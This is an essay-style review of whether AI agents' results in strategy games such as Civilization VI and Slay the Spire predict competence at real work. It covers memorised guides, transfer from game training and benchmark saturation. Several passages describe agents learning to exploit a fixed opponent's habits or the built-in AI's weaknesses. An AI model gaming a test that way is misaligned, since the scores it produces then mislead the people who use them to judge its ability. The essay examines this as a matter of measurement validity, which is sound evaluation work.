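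Empire-building games are the best of the three for studying how an agent chooses among several ways to win, notices a rival pursuing a different one, and keeps or breaks agreements. An Atari agent never has to give up one way of winning to pursue another, and a one-on-one StarCraft agent gains nothing by making its opponent stronger. Diplomacy tests negotiation more directly and costs less to run, but it has no technologies to research or cities to develop, so it can't test whether an agent will give up something now for growth much later.

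Larger games can reveal failures that separate tests of each ability would miss. An agent may scout well in one test and plan well in another, then neglect scouting once it has a plan to carry out. In the Civilization VI games, agents seldom requested a victory report, and a separate test of whether they could read one would not have revealed this. A reasonable objection is that if each ability has a cheaper test, a researcher could learn more for the same money by measuring them separately.

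Shorter games can help explain why an agent fails in long ones. If an agent loses a long game after missing a threat, a short test can check whether it recognizes the same threat when nothing else competes for its attention. An agent that passes the short test but still misses the threat in full games probably has trouble dividing its attention. If it fails both, it may not understand the threat.

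## Does playing well predict anything outside the game?

Researchers who study why an agent misses a threat in Civilization usually hope their findings will apply outside the game. A manager preparing a new product has to hire people months before they become useful and weigh the product against other demands on the same budget. The manager also doesn't know what competitors are planning, and may have to change course if one of them cuts its prices. A player building a spaceship in Civilization faces all of these difficulties at once, while most tests of agents examine them separately.

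Andrews and colleagues connected models to Civilization VI through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that companies also use to connect models to their own software. An agent therefore looks up information and gives orders in the game much as it would at work. The research organisation Epoch AI says that learning an unfamiliar game is a reasonable stand-in for learning a new job, because both involve working something out from scratch.

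A program can play a complex game very well without being able to do anything else. In Slay the Spire, a player fights through a tower while building a deck of cards. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous developer 8e9f, describes a program that won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting with one of the game's characters. The program learned from about 13.8 million games on a desktop computer and can play only Slay the Spire. Success by a general language model is better evidence of general ability because the model's skill doesn't come from millions of practice games, though it could still come from a strategy guide.

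### Strategy guides in the training data

People have been publishing advice on Civilization since 1991, and a language model was probably trained on much of it, so it may follow a standard opening without having worked out why the opening is good.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games and found signs of memorisation in Ace Attorney, a game about courtroom trials. Models whose output more closely resembled transcripts published by fans scored higher. When the researchers masked names, reworded the text and required the models to reason, this correlation disappeared, and the ranking now matched separate judgments of how well the models reasoned. Memory had therefore probably affected the original ranking.

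Civilization VI is harder to memorise, because each game makes the agent adapt to events that no guide describes. Results from the dungeon game NetHack give some evidence that guides alone aren't enough for a model to play well. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that several models struggled with the game in January 2026, but that GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, on 21 September, after 37,140 turns. Advice on NetHack has been online for decades, so the earlier models had presumably been trained on it too. But Astra also wrote its own harness and had access to the game's source code, so better play may not explain all of the improvement.

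Success in a game that people have written a lot about is poor evidence of how an agent would cope at work, where it will often face situations nobody has written about. Using a guide isn't cheating in itself, since new employees read manuals.

### Opponents with fixed habits

In Civilization VI, leaders controlled by the game's built-in AI judge other players by adding up points. In an example report from Andrews and colleagues, Babylon's attitude to the agent is +12, with 6 points for the agent's delegation, 3 for open borders, and 3 because Babylon's leader likes strong armies. France's attitude is +2, with 5 points for a delegation and 3 points off for a different form of government. A player can learn which gestures add points and repeat them with every leader. Human negotiators are less predictable, and some would accept a gift and give nothing back.

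In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small language model on simple games. One copy played against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. Another played against itself. The copy trained against Gemini improved less on separate reasoning tests than the one that played itself, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit Gemini. The rising win rate alone wouldn't show this, because a model that was improving in general would also win more often.

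Most of the language models in the Civilization tests played no practice games against the built-in AI, so any information they had about its weaknesses could have come only from text. The risk that good results come from exploiting those weaknesses is greater for the Freeciv programs that Huang and Xiao had models write, because the models developed the programs through practice games against the same AI that was later used to test them.

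### Rules that reward expansion

According to the playbook for the Civilization VI CivBench, an empire with three cities on turn 100 will struggle to catch one with five, and a Settler is usually the best thing to build when an agent has too few cities. This is sound advice under the game's rules, because each city adds to production, research and the supply of great people. A real government can't count on expansion to help in the same way. New territory may already have inhabitants who don't want to be governed, and it may cost more to run than it brings in.

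Research is also simpler in the game. Civilization VI has 67 technologies, and a player can look up what each one provides before researching it. The head of a real laboratory doesn't know what, if anything, the researchers will discover.

A strategy game can test planning without accurately modeling history, just as chess can without accurately modeling war. An agent that sees that the rules reward expansion, and expands, has understood its situation. But it is a mistake to treat its success as evidence about a business or a government in which growth has drawbacks that the game leaves out.

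Training on the game could make this worse if a model learned to expand by default. *Gym-V* (2026) found a small effect of this kind in much simpler games. Training on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses ice without falling through holes, lowered a model's score on the number puzzle 2048 by 2.7 points. The paper suggests that the model had learned a default strategy that suited FrozenLake but not 2048.

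### No people at the same controls

Andrews and colleagues do not report any games in which people played using the agents' 76 tools, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the agent or the interface.

Changes to an interface can greatly affect how well a model plays. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which GPT-6 Astra played the same 100 small games twice. It passed 9 per cent of them in real time and 75 per cent when the game paused for it to think. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40 per cent of runs without a harness did no better than random play. With a harness that described the game and kept notes, that share fell to about 13 per cent.

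Comparing the agents with people who use the ordinary screen and mouse would show how strong the agents are, and having people play with only the text tools would show how hard the interface is. If experienced players using the text tools also forgot to request victory reports, the agents' neglect would look more like a fault of the interface. These text-only games would be tedious, since 4,000 tool calls at ten seconds each take about 11 hours.

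Shorter games make human baselines more practical. Epoch AI tests models on part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours, and compares their scores with human scores. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored higher than the median person.

### What new maps and altered rules can fix

Testing on a new map exposes an agent that has memorised where to put its cities, as Wender and Watson's learner had. It is much less effective against an agent that relies on general advice, such as settling near rivers, which works on almost any map. The built-in AI also has the same habits on every map, so an agent can still exploit them.

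Andrews and colleagues have published the fixed maps that make their runs comparable, so a developer could now practise on them. Testers could avoid this by giving every agent in a round the same secret maps and making new ones for each round, but results from different rounds would then be harder to compare.

Changing a game's rules can expose an agent's reliance on published advice, and it can also reveal narrow learning. Liu, Che and colleagues trained a judge on one set of Freeciv rules, and it became much less accurate at spotting scoreboard traps under another. But an agent may score lower under new rules because what it had read no longer helps, or because the new version is harder. To tell these causes apart, researchers need people or a simple scripted player to try both versions.

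Neither remedy makes the game less orderly. The engine enforces any set of rules without exception and determines the winner, whereas colleagues at work may disagree about what the rules are and whether the job is finished. Only results from outside the game can show how much this difference matters.

### Do good players also do well on other tests?

*lmgame-Bench* compared the rankings of eight models on its games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. The rankings on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes without trapping them, were similar to those on tests of mathematics and programming. The rankings on Ace Attorney were closer to those on a language test.

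Eight models are too few to establish much. A rank correlation between eight models has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. Five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, so about five pairs would pass even if no game were related to any benchmark. The researchers also tried to predict the ranking on each game from five groups of benchmarks. Their predictions correlated with the true ranking at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. The close fit for Sokoban is weak evidence because the method has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to what appear to be the same eight models.

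Even a reliable correlation might only mean that some models are better than others at everything. What matters to someone choosing an agent is whether a game adds anything to a general measure of ability. A *partial correlation* answers this:

r = (r_gw − r_ga × r_wa) / √[(1 − r_ga²)(1 − r_wa²)]

Here r_gw is the correlation between a model's results in the game and its results at work, r_ga is the correlation between game results and general ability, and r_wa is the correlation between work results and general ability. Suppose r_gw is 0.70 and the other two are both 0.85. The partial correlation between game and work results, controlling for general ability, is then (0.70 − 0.7225) / 0.2775, or about −0.08. In this example, despite the high correlation between the two, game results add almost nothing to a prediction of work results once general ability is known.

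Nobody appears to have published such a figure for an empire-building game. The Civilization V CivBench rates only seven models, so even an ordinary rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Does practice at games improve anything else?

Training experiments can show cause and effect more directly, because researchers test the same model before and after it practises. In *SPIRAL*, the models played noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, and received a reward only for the result. After 400 training steps they took eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Other copies learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model. These are the average scores on the eight tests:

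| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The three models that gained most are *base models*, which have not yet had the usual instruction training. A base model can gain a lot just by learning to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer, which ordinary training would also teach it. On six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model had an average win rate of 18.7 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for a model with ordinary instruction training and 59.5 per cent for the model trained on all three games. Frontier models have already had extensive training, so the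 gains of 1.4 and 2.0 points are a better guide to what they might learn from such games, and gains that small could be due to chance.

Skills didn't always carry over between games either. Liu, Yu and colleagues took copies of a model, each trained on only one game, and had them play each other at Pig Dice, a game about when to stop taking risks. The copy trained on poker won 91.7 per cent of its games, while the one trained on negotiation won 1.1 per cent.

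*lmgame-Bench* trained the instruction-following model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small versions of Sokoban or Tetris. The table gives its scores on both games and several other tasks.

| Task | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (6×6 board) | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris (one type of piece) | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
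| Stacking blocks, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The shopping result gives the most reason to hope that games prepare agents for work, because the model had to search for products over several steps. But the researchers used the same style of instructions in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned how to respond in that format. In block stacking, the model improved greatly on the two-dimensional version but hardly changed when the researchers described the blocks in words, so it may mainly have learned to read grids rather than to plan better. It also got worse at database queries.

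Later experiments also gave mixed results. In *Gym-V*, models improved mainly at the game they had practised, with limited gains on others. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) found that for some games, practice on a different game helped more than practice on the game itself. Practice on exploration games and others involving space transferred best. The study also compared how different games changed a model's internal settings, but the similarity between two games' changes hardly predicted whether skill at one would help with the other.

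All of these games are far smaller than Civilization. A model might learn more from balancing competing demands over hundreds of turns than from playing noughts and crosses, but nobody appears to have tested whether training on a full empire-building game helps with anything else.

### Tests closer to work

Giving an agent real work is a more direct test of whether it can do a job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and short research reports. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help.

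Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. At about the same time, GPT-6 Astra was winning 98 per cent of its Slay the Spire games at the basic difficulty, so near-perfect play at a long strategy game doesn't guarantee competent work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that those two newer models also fell short of the standard for employees.

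The models did best on well-defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis. They did worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Civilization is also well defined, however complicated it becomes, because its designers have already decided what counts as success.

Two better-known tests differ in this way. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over a long period, and is scored on the money it ends up with. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the work is as good as a professional's. The index therefore measures whether a client would accept the work, which no game engine can do.

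Empire-building games test abilities that freelance projects and vending businesses mostly don't. A freelance project has no rival secretly trying to finish first, and the agent rarely has to switch goals halfway through. A vending business requires long-term consistency, but the goal is always to make more money, whereas a player in an empire-building game may have to choose between winning by spaceship and winning by alliance. Researchers can also reload a saved game and change a single decision, which they can't do with a real client.

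### How long does such a test last?

A test stops being useful when nearly every model passes it, and this can happen quickly. In Simon Chen's benchmark SpireClimb, models play Slay the Spire through the ordinary screen, clicking on cards and buttons. Win rates at the basic difficulty rose to over 90 per cent in only six months. When win rates are that high, it takes many games to tell models apart. By the formula used earlier for win rates, distinguishing a model that wins 98 per cent of its games from one that wins 99 per cent would take about 2,300 games each.

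Raising the difficulty restored the differences. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent of its games and GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent, while the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85 per cent. *AlphaDefect* (2026) cites another benchmark, SpireBench, on which frontier models roughly matched the average human player at this setting.

The same approach works less well in Civilization, where higher difficulty mostly gives the computer players larger bonuses. Andrews and colleagues have prepared a scenario called Cry Havoc, on a tiny map at the second-highest difficulty, but have not reported results from it. An agent at such a disadvantage has more reason to look for weaknesses in the built-in AI, so a win might be less informative about ordinary competition.

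Another option is to change the rules. Slay the Spire 2 came out in 2026, so models have had far less opportunity to read about it. GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of games at the sequel's hardest setting, where the best people win about 95 per cent. That setting is easier than the original's hardest. Compared with the original, Astra's odds of winning (wins divided by losses) were 2.6 times as high in the sequel, and the best people's were about 3.4 times as high. If Astra had depended heavily on published advice about the original, its odds should have risen much less than people's did. The comparison is rough because the human figures are estimates and good players bring experience from the first game.

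Results from specialised programs support the same conclusion. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) reports that Spire Mentor, which runs 8,000 simulations before each combat decision, won 14 per cent of games at the sequel's hardest setting. Astra, which was not built for the game, did better.

Models can also play one another, so the opposition improves as they do. But a win rate between models doesn't show whether they are all getting better. In *SPIRAL*, the model won 51 to 52 per cent of its games against a slightly older copy of itself throughout training, even as its reasoning scores rose. Games against people or the frozen set of opponents described earlier would show whether the models are improving. The connection that Andrews and colleagues use for Civilization VI supports only one agent per game, so models can't play one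 another through it.

Choosing an obscure game doesn't keep results current for much longer either. Epoch AI picked Earthborne Rangers partly because models were unlikely to know it well, and at first the models showed little sign of improving with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve substantially over ten games. The published Civilization VI games date from April 2026, before any of these models existed, so three wins in 23 games may already be a poor guide to what current agents can do.
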